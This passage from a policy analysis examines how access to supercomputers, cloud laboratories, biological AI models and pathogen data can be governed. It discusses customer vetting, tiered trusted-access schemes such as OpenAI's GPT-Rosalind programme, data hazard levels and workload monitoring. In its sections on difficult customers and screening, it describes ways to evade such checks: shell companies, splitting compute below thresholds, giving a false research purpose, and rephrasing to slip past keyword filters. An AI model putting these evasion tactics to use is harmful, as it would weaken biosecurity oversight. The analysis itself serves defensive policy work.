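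The study has six steps. The host first identifies the laws and contracts that apply and works out which decisions they leave open. It then states its own values and looks for conflicts between them. It presents those conflicts to the people affected and turns their answers into recommendations. If a conflict remains, the host reconsiders its values.

For SURF, the main law was the regulation governing Europe's shared supercomputers. Half of the machine's time belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership that includes the EU, its member states and private companies. This half is for civilian uses, including dual-use cybersecurity. Up to 20% of it can go to paying commercial users, who do not have to queue for peer review. SURF and its partners can set their own rules for the other half, within limits.

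SURF had already named its values as autonomy, justice and humanity, and these conflicted over how much it should know about its users. Collecting or publishing details of who used the machine, and how, would make the system more transparent, but could also expose researchers whose work was sensitive or commercially valuable.

Lane and colleagues put these conflicts to a workshop at SURF on 6 February 2025. The participants came from SURF, Dutch and Belgian research institutions, a Dutch government inspectorate and a centre that studies quantum technology and society. They had several worries about enforcement:

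- **Definitions.** If SURF gave priority to companies doing research and development, a company might describe ordinary commercial work as research. SURF would need a definition that it could apply consistently and that users could not exploit.
- **Monitoring.** Observing a quantum algorithm while it runs disrupts it. SURF cannot simply watch a calculation to see whether it matches the application.
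- **Responsibility.** Participants were unsure how far SURF was responsible for what people did with the machine, and at what point supervision became paternalistic.

Lane and colleagues add that there has been little discussion of how to control what people do on ordinary supercomputers once they have access. The difficulty of observing the calculation is unique to quantum machines, but any computing centre could have the other two problems.

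One suggestion was to ask users for a clear, detailed plan of what they intended to do. Participants preferred this to requiring users to submit their code, which they considered too paternalistic. A plan adds an "effort barrier" (the study's term) to misuse, because someone with a hidden purpose would have to invent a convincing project.

Another suggestion was for an expert panel to assess whether a project needed a quantum computer or would run better on an ordinary supercomputer or simulator. Users would get useful advice, and SURF would learn more about their work without appearing to police it.

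Lane and colleagues describe the written plan as a way to cope with the problem rather than solve it. A skilled team could write a plausible plan for a false project, and a panel that only considered whether the machine suited the work could approve something dangerous. But the panel might notice that a project made no scientific sense, which a search of company registers would never reveal. This argument comes from one workshop, and SURF has not tested either remedy.

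Participants also discussed sorting projects by purpose into military, civilian and dual-use. They expected this to become important only after researchers had learned to use the machine and developed applications for it. Waiting until then seems reasonable for a 16-qubit machine, but would be risky for a computer that was already powerful when it opened.

### Remotely operated laboratories

Operators of cloud laboratories face the same choice about whom to admit. In these automated laboratories, a customer designs an experiment through a website, robots carry it out, and the customer downloads the results. Carnegie Mellon University set one up with a private company in 2021. The virologist could use one to test her protein designs without doing the lab work by hand.

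New customers generally provide personal information, a company or university affiliation and payment details, according to Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*. They warn that screening is limited and might not deter a determined customer who can hide their identity and intentions. Many biotechnology start-ups also have small staffs and may not have set up proper compliance checks.

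A laboratory can learn more about a customer's project than a cloud company can, because the customer plans the experiment in the laboratory's own software and may send the laboratory chemicals or biological samples. Someone with the right training could compare the plan and materials with the project's stated purpose. If a customer in another country sends a pathogen on an export-control list, the shipment may need a licence, which gives a government a chance to examine the project too.

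A customer could still hide a small amount of a toxic substance among many other experimental products, although Brockmann and colleagues think an attempt to make a large quantity would probably attract attention. They expect cloud laboratories to help develop and test a weapon but not produce it on a military scale. Customers also need laboratory experience to design an experiment and understand why it failed.

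### Difficult customers

Someone who cannot rent computing openly could register a shell company with a respectable name and a director who has no record. The company would pass an identity check because it exists. To identify the customer behind it, the provider would have to trace the money and the owners, perhaps through several countries. Egan and Heim expected a new US register of company owners to make this easier, but the Treasury has since exempted companies formed in the United States.

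Avellar and Grunewald accept that a sophisticated group could set up or buy a company with a good reason to use a lot of computing. A provider might still notice that a firm with three employees and no products was spending millions of dollars on computing. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make spot checks, which is realistic if the scheme covers only a few very large customers.

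A customer could avoid a limit on computing by splitting the work among several providers. Bank customers have used a similar method. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers began making several smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. If the computing threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a customer needs 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, dividing the work equally among three providers would use only 40% of the threshold at each, which would not trigger even the first warning.

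Splitting work across providers is inconvenient for someone training a large AI model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best in one place. It is much easier for someone testing a million molecules, since each can be tested separately. Providers could detect splitting by comparing customer lists, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. It works only if the customer uses the same identity with both, so a person using a different shell company with each provider could still avoid detection.

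Suppose the virologist shares the password to her university's account with four students and a visiting researcher. The provider can confirm in minutes that the university exists, but it would know nothing about five of the six people using the account. The check that Egan and Heim designed for companies would not help much, because it covers owners, directors and board members, and a university's board probably doesn't know about the project.

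Separate logins would at least show who ran each job, but the university would still have to tell the provider who belonged to the group and who had left. Brockmann and colleagues raise a more serious case for cloud laboratories, in which a secret state weapons programme places its orders through a real national university. All the identity documents would be genuine, so a reviewer who examined the project itself would be more likely to notice something wrong than one who only checked identities.

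Some capable independent researchers, such as retired chemists or amateur biologists who do genetic engineering in community laboratories, have no institution to vouch for them. A commercial cloud company may require only a credit card, but a cloud laboratory generally asks for an affiliation, and SURF's supercomputer, Snellius, serves organisations. Lane and colleagues leave open whether unaffiliated people should be able to use SURF's machines.

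Requiring an institutional affiliation would exclude honest amateurs, and a dishonest applicant could meet the requirement by registering a company. It would be fairer to verify each applicant's identity, start with a small allowance of computing and ask for a written plan. This would take more staff time per user than checking a university once and admitting everyone who works there.

### Cost and foreign competition

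Customer checks are expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They argue that their scheme would be much cheaper because it would cover few customers, who already have the necessary documents for their banks. Most of the providers would be companies the size of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Microsoft had already called for such checks.

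This argument is convincing for a threshold as high as theirs. It does not apply to the 2024 proposal, which would have covered free trials, or to a scheme with a threshold low enough to include biological models. Egan and Heim suggest a compromise, with a light identity check for everyone and the full check for the largest users. The light check would save the most money if it skipped tracing ownership, but it would then miss shell companies.

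The other objection is that customers would leave. A company that wanted to keep its research private could rent from a provider in a country with weaker rules, and the United States would lose both the business and the chance to see who was using the machines. This is one reason Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers. They want allied countries to adopt similar checks, with an international body to coordinate them, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. If persuasion failed, the United States could threaten to withhold its chips.

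The November 2026 rule already uses American control of chips in this way. A large Chinese customer cannot avoid the rule by moving from one foreign data centre to another if both use advanced American chips. The customer could still move to a data centre that uses Chinese chips. The appeal of that move depends on how good those chips are and how many are available, and Egan and Heim do not estimate how many customers would switch.

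## Restricting access to biological models and data

Protein design usually uses too little computing to fall under a computing limit, so someone who wants to do it has little reason to look for a data centre with weaker rules. Overseers have therefore concentrated on models and their training data, which can be harder to get than computing.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* argues for restricting access to data because computers and code are now easy to obtain, while measuring how a virus behaves still takes money, equipment and expertise. The laboratory that makes the measurements can decide who receives them. A developer can similarly control access to a model as long as it stays on the developer's own servers. The developer of a protein model also knows that its users are doing biology, while a cloud company renting chips to them may not.

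An access rule that applied only to specialised models trained on biological data would miss general-purpose models that can design proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do so using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets.

### Why filters are not enough

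Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that letting anyone use a model and blocking dangerous requests and results works badly in biology, because software cannot reliably identify which results are dangerous.

The crudest filters look for keywords, such as the name of a toxin, and users can evade them by rephrasing. They are even less useful for protein models, which take sequences instead of sentences. A homology search is a better filter. It compares each new sequence with a library of known ones and flags close matches. This catches copies of known toxins but misses a new protein that does the same damage with a sequence unlike any in the library. Catching such a protein would require predicting what it does in the body from its sequence, which no current method does reliably.

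A stricter filter would catch more misuse but also block more legitimate work. Vaccine designers handle viral sequences every day, so the filter would flag their work much more often than that of most other scientists.

Feldman and colleagues would keep the filters but not base any decision on them alone. The host of a model would also consider whether it trusts the user. They take this idea from the banking rules that inspired Egan and Heim's scheme for renting out chips, and they add a role for the scientist's own institution, which that scheme lacked.

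### Three tiers of checks

Suppose the virologist wants to use a protein-design model that its developer runs on its own servers. Under the scheme, she applies through her university rather than to the developer. The university checks who she is, what her job is, whether the proposed use is legitimate, and whether she is on a government exclusion list, such as the Treasury's sanctions list. The developer keeps its own list of institutions whose checks it accepts, and gives her access if her university is on that list.

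In the first tier, each developer sets its own criteria for trusting an institution, which might include a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is already subject to oversight, or a clean compliance record. The criteria are stricter for riskier models. A small protein model might be open to most universities, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open only to a few institutions with strong oversight.

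The university is much better placed than a cloud company to do this, because it knows, or can find out, who belongs to the virologist's group.

American laboratories already handle dangerous pathogens in a similar way. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the law determines which agents need control and who may never have access, and the Justice Department assesses the risk posed by individuals. The laboratory then decides day to day who can work with the agents.

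Retired chemists and other independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them. The sponsor would vet the person and the project, and would risk its own standing with developers. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. That inference seems hasty, since a university might turn down a harmless amateur because its lawyers saw no benefit in agreeing.

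In the second tier, the developer screens the model's output with software that compares each sequence with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If the software finds a match that the user's stated purpose does not explain, the developer can freeze the result, and a person reviews it.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with two users who generate similar sequences that resemble parts of a virus. One is developing an influenza vaccine. The software flags her work, but a reviewer sees that vaccine research would naturally produce such sequences and lets her continue. The other user said he was analysing mitochondrial genomes, the DNA in the structures that supply a cell with energy. That work gives him no obvious reason to generate influenza-like sequences, so his case goes to a closer review.

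The stated purpose makes an imperfect filter more useful, because the reviewer can clear the vaccine researcher quickly and spend time on the second user. But the filter caught the second user only because his sequence looked like a known virus. If he had disguised the design well enough, nobody would have compared it with his application.

A careful attacker would also claim to be developing an influenza vaccine rather than studying mitochondria, so that his work with viral sequences would look normal. The developer would have to rely on the attacker's university to notice that he had no vaccine project, so the second tier is only as good as the first against anyone who plans the lie in advance.

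The third tier tracks each user's activity over time, because one odd result may mean nothing. It records repeated flagged sequences and logins at unexpected times. When these signals pass a threshold, a person reviews the user's whole record before anyone suspends the account.

A user who breaks the rules loses access. A university that keeps vouching for such users could lose access for everyone who works there. Developers would also share a list of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that someone banned by one developer could not get access from another.

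The shared list makes the scheme much stronger, but it also makes mistakes much more harmful, because one company's error could shut a scientist out of most of the leading tools. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to each developer, which is a serious omission when one developer's decision affects access to all the others' tools.

Their paper proposes a design but reports no trial of it. They accept that the thresholds would need tuning in practice, that a government could set up a front institution, and that a genuine employee could misuse a model slowly enough to avoid notice. They expect the scheme to work best against people acting alone.

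### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI started a programme with some of the same features in April 2026, when it launched a life-sciences model called GPT-Rosalind. At first only approved business customers in the United States could use it. In September the company opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

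Approved users get a model that refuses fewer requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the June version, the company trained the model to answer sophisticated biology questions that its public counterpart, GPT-5.5, may refuse. It still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also gave the model extra training in useful biology. On a test of real laboratory procedures, it scored 63.2%, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5.

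OpenAI had not specifically trained the restricted model on virology, and it scored below GPT-5.5 on a test of fixing failed virology experiments. On a DNA-design test, it fell well short of OpenAI's threshold for concern, which was beating the free program Ledidi 80% of the time. So the model that the programme restricted in June answered more questions but did not have exceptional knowledge of viruses. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for the next version, adds biological tests, including one on how coronaviruses enter cells.

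By late 2026 OpenAI had several routes to these capabilities:

| Route | Who can apply | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose biology work fits their mission | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for everyday science, with stricter monitoring than Research |
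| Rosalind Research | The same, after a further review | GPT-6 and GPT-5.5 versions for frontier biology |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, without the programming interface |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams anywhere that are building defences | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the programming interface |

The virologist could use the Academic Plan, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026 in *Bringing GPT‑Rosalind to academic research labs*. The head of her laboratory would apply. Approval would not extend to other departments or laboratories at the university, even for people with a university email address, according to OpenAI's user guide, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. She also couldn't give her password to a collaborator elsewhere, because approval covers only internal work by authorised people. Customers may not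 build the model into a product for outsiders.

An organisation has to show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has proper safety oversight, and can keep unauthorised people out. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form also led to a check of the applicant's government ID.

The conditions for using mainline models are demanding too. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out terms under which a customer must:

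- use the programme only for the activities in its approved application
- have a way for staff to report misconduct, and a named person responsible for insider threats
- tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access
- pay any damages owed to third parties if its use breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that the law forbids from agreeing to this.

OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Feldman and colleagues rely mainly on the threat of losing access to make institutions vet people carefully. The clause on damages adds a financial reason to do so, though it may also deter cautious universities from applying.

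OpenAI's programme is looser than the three-tier scheme in one respect. OpenAI uses automatic monitors to block unsafe answers from its more widely available flagship models as they are produced, but it did not do this for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Software classifiers, and sometimes specialists, check for misuse, and OpenAI can then question the customer or withdraw access. An approved user could receive a dangerous answer before anyone reviewed it.

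This makes sense if the admission checks are good. Automatic blocking would interrupt the legitimate scientists the programme is meant to help and return OpenAI to relying on filters. But preventing misuse then depends mostly on the admission checks, and the system card includes no figures for rejected applicants or revoked accounts that would help an outsider judge how strict they are.

Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI announced in May 2026, uses the same kind of vetting to give people who work on defence access to the model. Academics, charities, small or medium-sized companies, and teams linked to governments can apply. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants must explain what they will build, why AI would help, how they will work responsibly and how they will share the results.

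At the same time, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI could help it choose candidates for medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen altered enzymes, both for therapies and for studying new biological threats, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Studying new threats is dual-use research because a team trying to stop a threat needs much of the knowledge that an attacker would.

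OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets one firm limit on this work, excluding designing, planning, carrying out or troubleshooting dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by reference to US government policy. This limit can apply earlier than the federal policy usually does, when a scientist is still asking the model for a design.

In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, but gave the weights only to academics who applied for them for non-commercial use. These terms also protected the company's commercial interests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began using real-time filters to block help with biological weapons and set up a process to exempt vetted customers.

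### Ranking pathogen data by hazard

Controls on data apply before a developer trains a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
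| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed, with logs of use and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Which animals a virus can infect, or how long it survives in the environment | Users prove their identity and log in with a hardware key |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
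| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than natural strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest technical controls |

The virologist's project would involve data at several levels. The sequence of an ordinary influenza protein is level 1. Measurements of which mutations help the virus escape antibodies would probably be level 3. If some of the variants escaped better than any natural strain, the data on them could be level 4, because influenza can cause pandemics.

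A researcher would propose a level for her data before starting to collect it. A committee at her university or in her region would then review the proposal by a guaranteed deadline. A new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, would write the rules and handle the most worrying kinds of experiment. The researcher could appeal to an independent body.

The proposed rules emphasize deadlines and appeals because of problems with an existing system. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, uses committees to control access to human genetic data. Scientists have waited months for decisions that some found arbitrary and that are difficult or impossible to appeal. The rules would also apply to private companies, which most US research oversight covers only if they take federal money.

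The proposal criticises older policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", since non-experts can answer that in different ways. But its own draft definitions use the same phrase. A level 3 dataset, for example, is one "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model about properties such as immune evasion. The Board would have to replace the phrase with specific viruses, types of measurement and amounts of data before two committees could be expected to agree.

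The rankings also depend on an assumption about how AI models learn. They place measurements of what a virus does at a higher level of danger than its genome alone, because it is hard to predict from a genome how a virus will behave in a living body. But some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and researchers have used genome models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. If models can learn enough from sequences, level 1 data, a large amount of which is already public, are more hazardous than their ranking suggests.

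During a serious outbreak, the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible would be lifted so that scientists could share the data immediately. This is sensible for public health, but some of the most useful data on a pandemic virus would become public when laboratories were producing the most of it.

A data provider could also mark each copy of a DNA sequence it shares, so that investigators could tell which copy a leaked file came from. Several three-letter DNA codes can stand for the same amino acid, so the provider could hide an identifier in its choice of codes without changing the protein. The mark is hard to preserve through editing and laboratory work, and converting the DNA sequence into a protein sequence removes it.

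Database operators can also plant decoys, such as a record of a protein that could never fold. Legitimate researchers should have no reason to open it, so anyone who does may be misusing the data. The decoy has to be convincing enough to fool a thief, but it must not end up in legitimate research.

### Analysing data without taking a copy

Under the proposal, data at the two highest levels would stay inside a trusted research environment. Scientists would send their code to the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States.

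A virologist who wanted to train a model to predict which influenza mutations defeat antibodies would first sign an agreement and prove her identity. Her code would run on an isolated machine with no incoming internet connection, and the system would record the job. A reviewer would check her results before she received them. She could take away a summary of the model's accuracy, but not the underlying measurements.

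She could not take her trained model either, if it had learned from highly hazardous data. A model can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with the weights could try to extract them. The weights would also give that person the ability that the restrictions are meant to control. She would have to keep using the model inside the environment unless she could persuade the operators that it was safe to release.

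Checking results for biological danger is likely to be harder than checking them for privacy. A reviewer of health research mainly needs to make sure that nobody can identify a patient. A virologist's result might be a list of ten mutations expected to defeat current antibodies, which a vaccine designer needs but an attacker could also use. Content filters present the same difficulty, but a reviewer has more time and a much better idea of who is asking.

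These environments are also expensive. Existing ones have served many health researchers but have not generally had to support large AI training runs, which need a lot of secure computing. Under the proposal, Congress would pay for a shared platform, and user fees would cover part of its running costs. Without a shared platform, the rules would favour large institutions that could afford to build their own.

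### Models that anyone can download

None of the access controls on models affect someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer. Feldman and colleagues say that their scheme cannot work for open-source models. A skilled enough user can also remove any safeguards the developer built in.

The research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models and reported in 2025 that only 3% had any safeguards.

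The 3% figure overstates the problem, since many biological models could not help anyone do serious harm and don't need safeguards. A greater concern is that most of the potentially dangerous tools in the analysis Chan and colleagues cite were fully open source. An attacker who only needs a good protein-design program can probably find one, however tightly OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind.

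Access controls can still help when a hosted model does something important that no downloadable model can, but only until another developer releases a downloadable model that is as good. Feldman and colleagues want the US government to help preserve the gap between hosted and downloadable models by using funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological models on their developers' servers. They expect this to slow the spread of dangerous tools but not stop it. It would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

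Developers can make downloadable models less dangerous by leaving hazardous data out of training. ESM3, a protein-design model, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left out viral proteins. A similar gap in Evo 2's training data left it poor at predicting how mutations would affect human viruses.

Later retraining restored some of Evo 2's missing ability, a result that either side can cite. A critic can point out that a team with ordinary skills could undo the protection. A supporter can reply that the team needed the data to do it, so controlling the data would have made the protection last longer.

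*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* takes the second view. It concludes that if the most hazardous measurements are hard to get, developers can publish their models with less worry that someone will retrain them for harm, which may appeal to supporters of open science. The proposal's weakness is that it covers only new data. The genomes used to retrain Evo 2 already existed, and withdrawing every copy of a public genome would be very hard. Restricting new data would help most with detailed measurements that no laboratory has made yet.

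Restricting access to biological data would also need support from other countries. Keeping a dataset in a secure environment at a laboratory in the United States does little to limit access if a laboratory in another country publishes the same measurements.

The other main response is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which works the same way whichever model produced the sequence. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* summarises a White House proposal to require every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen sequences and verify their customers. The proposal includes enforcement, but it would not cover a private company with no federal research money.

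Feldman and colleagues support screening but do not think it is enough. Someone could order from a foreign supplier, or pass a design to another person without making it. Screening software also shares the weaknesses of content filters, which is why it often missed dangerous proteins researchers rewrote with AI.

Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company that was among the first participants in Rosalind Biodefense, screens DNA orders by what a sequence would do as well as what it looks like, and is testing GPT-Rosalind as part of the system. If it succeeds, suppliers could recognise a dangerous protein that nobody had seen before, including one generated by a downloaded model. But this requires software to predict function from sequence, which Feldman and colleagues think current tools cannot do.

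## Finding out what a computer is being used for

The developer of a downloadable protein-design model cannot see what people do with it, but whoever runs the computer sometimes can. A cloud company or supercomputing centre has bills and job logs, and it can measure the electricity its machines draw. It can also read the customer's code and data if its rules allow. Reading code and data reveals the most about the research but also intrudes most on the researcher, while checking bills does the least of both.

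### Safeguard plans for exported supercomputers

The US government used to ask for nearly all of this evidence as a condition of exporting some supercomputers. A buyer in a tier 3 country, such as Russia or China, had to sign a security safeguard plan before the American manufacturer could get a licence. Most commercial buyers only had to certify how they would use the machine, but officials could demand more if the buyer or the computer's speed worried them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the standard terms. The agency still required these plans after it amended its rules in 2006.

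The buyer agreed to run only work that BIS had approved. The plan prohibited work on nuclear explosives, on missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction, and on factories for chemical or biological weapons. The buyer also could not resell the computer or make it faster without permission.

The rest of the plan dealt with how anyone would know whether the buyer was keeping to these terms:

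- Software on the machine had to keep out unauthorised people and record who used it.
- Security staff had to monitor the computer around the clock, check the logs and keep them for at least two years.
- Staff had to inspect programs when necessary and remove any that broke the licence conditions.
- Nobody could run programs from another location unless BIS had agreed to it.
- US officials could visit at short notice to examine the programs, the logs and the list of users.

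The limit on remote use covered anyone who could create, load or run a program. It did not cover a bank clerk who typed a transaction into a program that BIS had already approved. This distinction was sensible because the clerk could not use the computer for a new purpose.

The plan was weak because the buyer's own staff did the daily checking. An American official who visited once a year would mostly read records kept by the people under inspection, and could visit only if the host country cooperated.

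### An American engineer in Beijing

When IBM sold a supercomputer to the China Meteorological Administration, the US export licence required a US citizen to read the machine's logs and check how the agency was using it. IBM gave the job to Zaphiris Christidis, an engineer who was already in China tuning the weather programs. He later described the work to The Next Platform, a computing news site.

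The computer logged details of each program run, such as the program's name and how long it took. Every three months Christidis sorted the programs into groups, compiled statistics by user and application, and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. Officials from the US embassy and the Defense Department occasionally came to ask what he thought. He told them nothing had ever looked suspicious.

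Christidis pointed out that nobody would name a file after a nuclear explosion, so he could not simply search for alarming names. He was more likely than most reviewers to notice something odd, because he had worked on the weather programs and knew how they should behave. Weather forecasting is also an easy case, since a forecasting centre runs much the same programs every day, whereas a university supercomputer may serve hundreds of unrelated projects.

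His clean reports don't show how good the checks were, since there may have been nothing to find. The Next Platform argued that the Chinese government would not choose an American computer for secret work. If so, the reviews may have kept weapons work off that machine without stopping it elsewhere.

### What a bill reveals

Cloud companies bill some customers by the second or the hour and let others reserve machines for days or months, as Heim and colleagues describe. The formula for turning these records into a total number of operations is simple:

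operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the number of operations one chip could in theory do per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the customer achieved.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers calculate this for each customer, check the result against the total hours billed, and report to BIS or an approved auditor twice a year. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help AI developers work out whether their models reach the thresholds in EU law, include the same formula.

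In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Chip-hours already combine the number of chips with the time, so 370 chips running for 1,000 hours would give the same figure. The calculation has three steps:

1. 370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds = 1.33 × 10<sup>9</sup> chip-seconds.
2. Multiplying by a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second gives 1.32 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
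3. Multiplying by an assumed utilisation of 50% gives about 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

The hours come from the bill and the speed from the chip's maker, but utilisation is often a guess. If the chips had achieved only 30% of their peak speed, the total would have been about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. That is 40% below the original estimate, exceeding the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows developers.

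The uncertainty doesn't always matter. This job would have exceeded the 2023 US threshold for biological models, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, even at 10% utilisation. A more serious problem is that a bill doesn't show whether the customer trained a model on biological sequences, or whether there was a model at all. A climate simulation could use the same chips for the same number of hours.

Providers can learn a little more from the traffic between chips. Chips that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same problem, so a provider can tell one very large job from a thousand small ones. Heim and colleagues want providers to explain in their terms of service how they collect, store and use such information.

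Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective, but an audit would show only a small bill whether the account belonged to the virologist or to someone using the same tools to design a toxin.

### Identifying the program

A job log can add the program's name, but the name may mean very little. Many compilers, which turn a programmer's code into a program a computer can run, name that program "a.out" by default. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) gives this as an example of how uninformative the logs of scientific computers can be. Users can also give a job any name they like.

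A computing centre can identify a program more reliably from the file itself. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, did this with fuzzy hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single character in the file changes, so it can only find exact copies, whereas similar files have similar fuzzy hashes. Security companies use fuzzy hashes to recognise new versions of known malware.

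The method scores similarity from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared the function names inside two versions of OpenMalaria, a program for modelling malaria, the score was 79. Ordinary hashes of the two versions would have shown no similarity.

Researchers tested a classifier that identifies scientific applications on 5,333 files from 92 applications at the University of Basel. They left some applications out of the training data to see whether the classifier would label them as unknown instead of guessing. The classifier's F1 score was 90%. This score combines precision, the share of the classifier's identifications that are right, with recall, the share of true examples it finds.

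This could help a centre notice when a group that had always run a climate model began running an unknown program. The group might have changed its plans, or someone might have stolen a password. The centre would not need to keep copies of users' files or read them.

The test used software that the university had installed for everyone, though, and none of it was harmful. Programs scientists write themselves are likely to be harder to classify. The method also works less well for software written in Python, a language that many scientists and most AI developers use, because the file the computer runs is then usually Python itself, which is the same for everyone.

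Even with perfect identification, the centre would learn only which tool a scientist had used. The virologist and an attacker might well download the same protein-design program.

### Recognising programs from a rack's electricity

A program's power use rises and falls as it calculates, waits for data and writes results. Copos and Peisert wanted to know whether these changes were distinctive enough to identify the program. They were worried about people who used public supercomputers for private gain, such as researchers caught mining cryptocurrency on a US government-funded machine in 2014.

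The researchers did the work between 2015 and 2017 at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. A single sensor measured the electric current entering a rack of 36 computers 120 times a second. The researchers ran 12 test programs that imitate common scientific calculations, 50 times each, and dropped the two that finished too quickly to analyse. Their software cut each recording into two-second pieces, examined four pieces at a time, and learned the pattern of current for each of the remaining ten programs.

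When only one program was running, the software could identify most of them with precision and recall as high as 90%, according to the paper's summary. The detailed results range from perfect to nearly useless:

| Program | Type of calculation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINIFE | Finite-element equations, which engineers use to model solid objects | 100% | 100% |
| BT | Equations from fluid dynamics | 94% | 97% |
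| MG | Equations solved on several grids | 100% | 55% |
| EP | Many independent calculations | 51% | 76% |
| CG | Large systems of linear equations | 50% | 3% |
| IS | Sorting whole numbers | 17% | 100% |

The software found every run of the sorting program, but most of what it labeled as sorting was something else. It often confused EP with CG because both had a fairly steady current with no distinctive pattern.

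A rack usually runs several jobs at once. The researchers imitated this by adding recordings together, which is realistic because the currents drawn by separate computers also add up. Average accuracy fell as they added more programs. Precision fell more than recall, so the main effect was more false identifications. With ten other programs running, the software could still recognise MINIFE about 93% of the time because MINIFE used a lot of power, but the software's results for another fluid-dynamics program, SP, became much worse.

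Some of this loss was unavoidable because a mixed recording contains less information about each program. The researchers estimated the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the mixed recordings, and their method came within 15 to 20% of it.

The experiment was a favourable test in some ways. Each program worked on the same input every time, and the software could only recognise programs it had already seen. Copos and Peisert reply that between 10 and 50 applications account for most of the work at many centres, so a centre could learn to recognise the common ones. Their reply seems fair for detecting cryptocurrency mining, which looks unlike ordinary science. Recognising common applications would help much less with dual-use research, where the harmful job may use one of them.

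### Later work on AI chips

Most recent studies have tried to sort jobs run on graphics processors, which do most AI work, into broad types. In *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2019) distinguished authorised from illicit programs on four generations of graphics processors with more than 95% accuracy. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published labelled monitoring records from a working cluster so that other researchers could compare their methods. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on this kind of data have recognised AI training across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

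Supercomputing centres already collect much of the necessary information. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) used readings from the chips of Perlmutter, a large American supercomputer, to show that moving data, rather than arithmetic, limited the speed of 81% of jobs. This is useful for planning the next machine, but a category that includes four-fifths of all jobs is little help in working out what any one of them is for.

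An overseer would like to know which scientific field a computing job belongs to. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs*, a 2025 study of a working supercomputer, linked jobs to their use of processors, memory and power, but left the relationship between power use and scientific field for future work.

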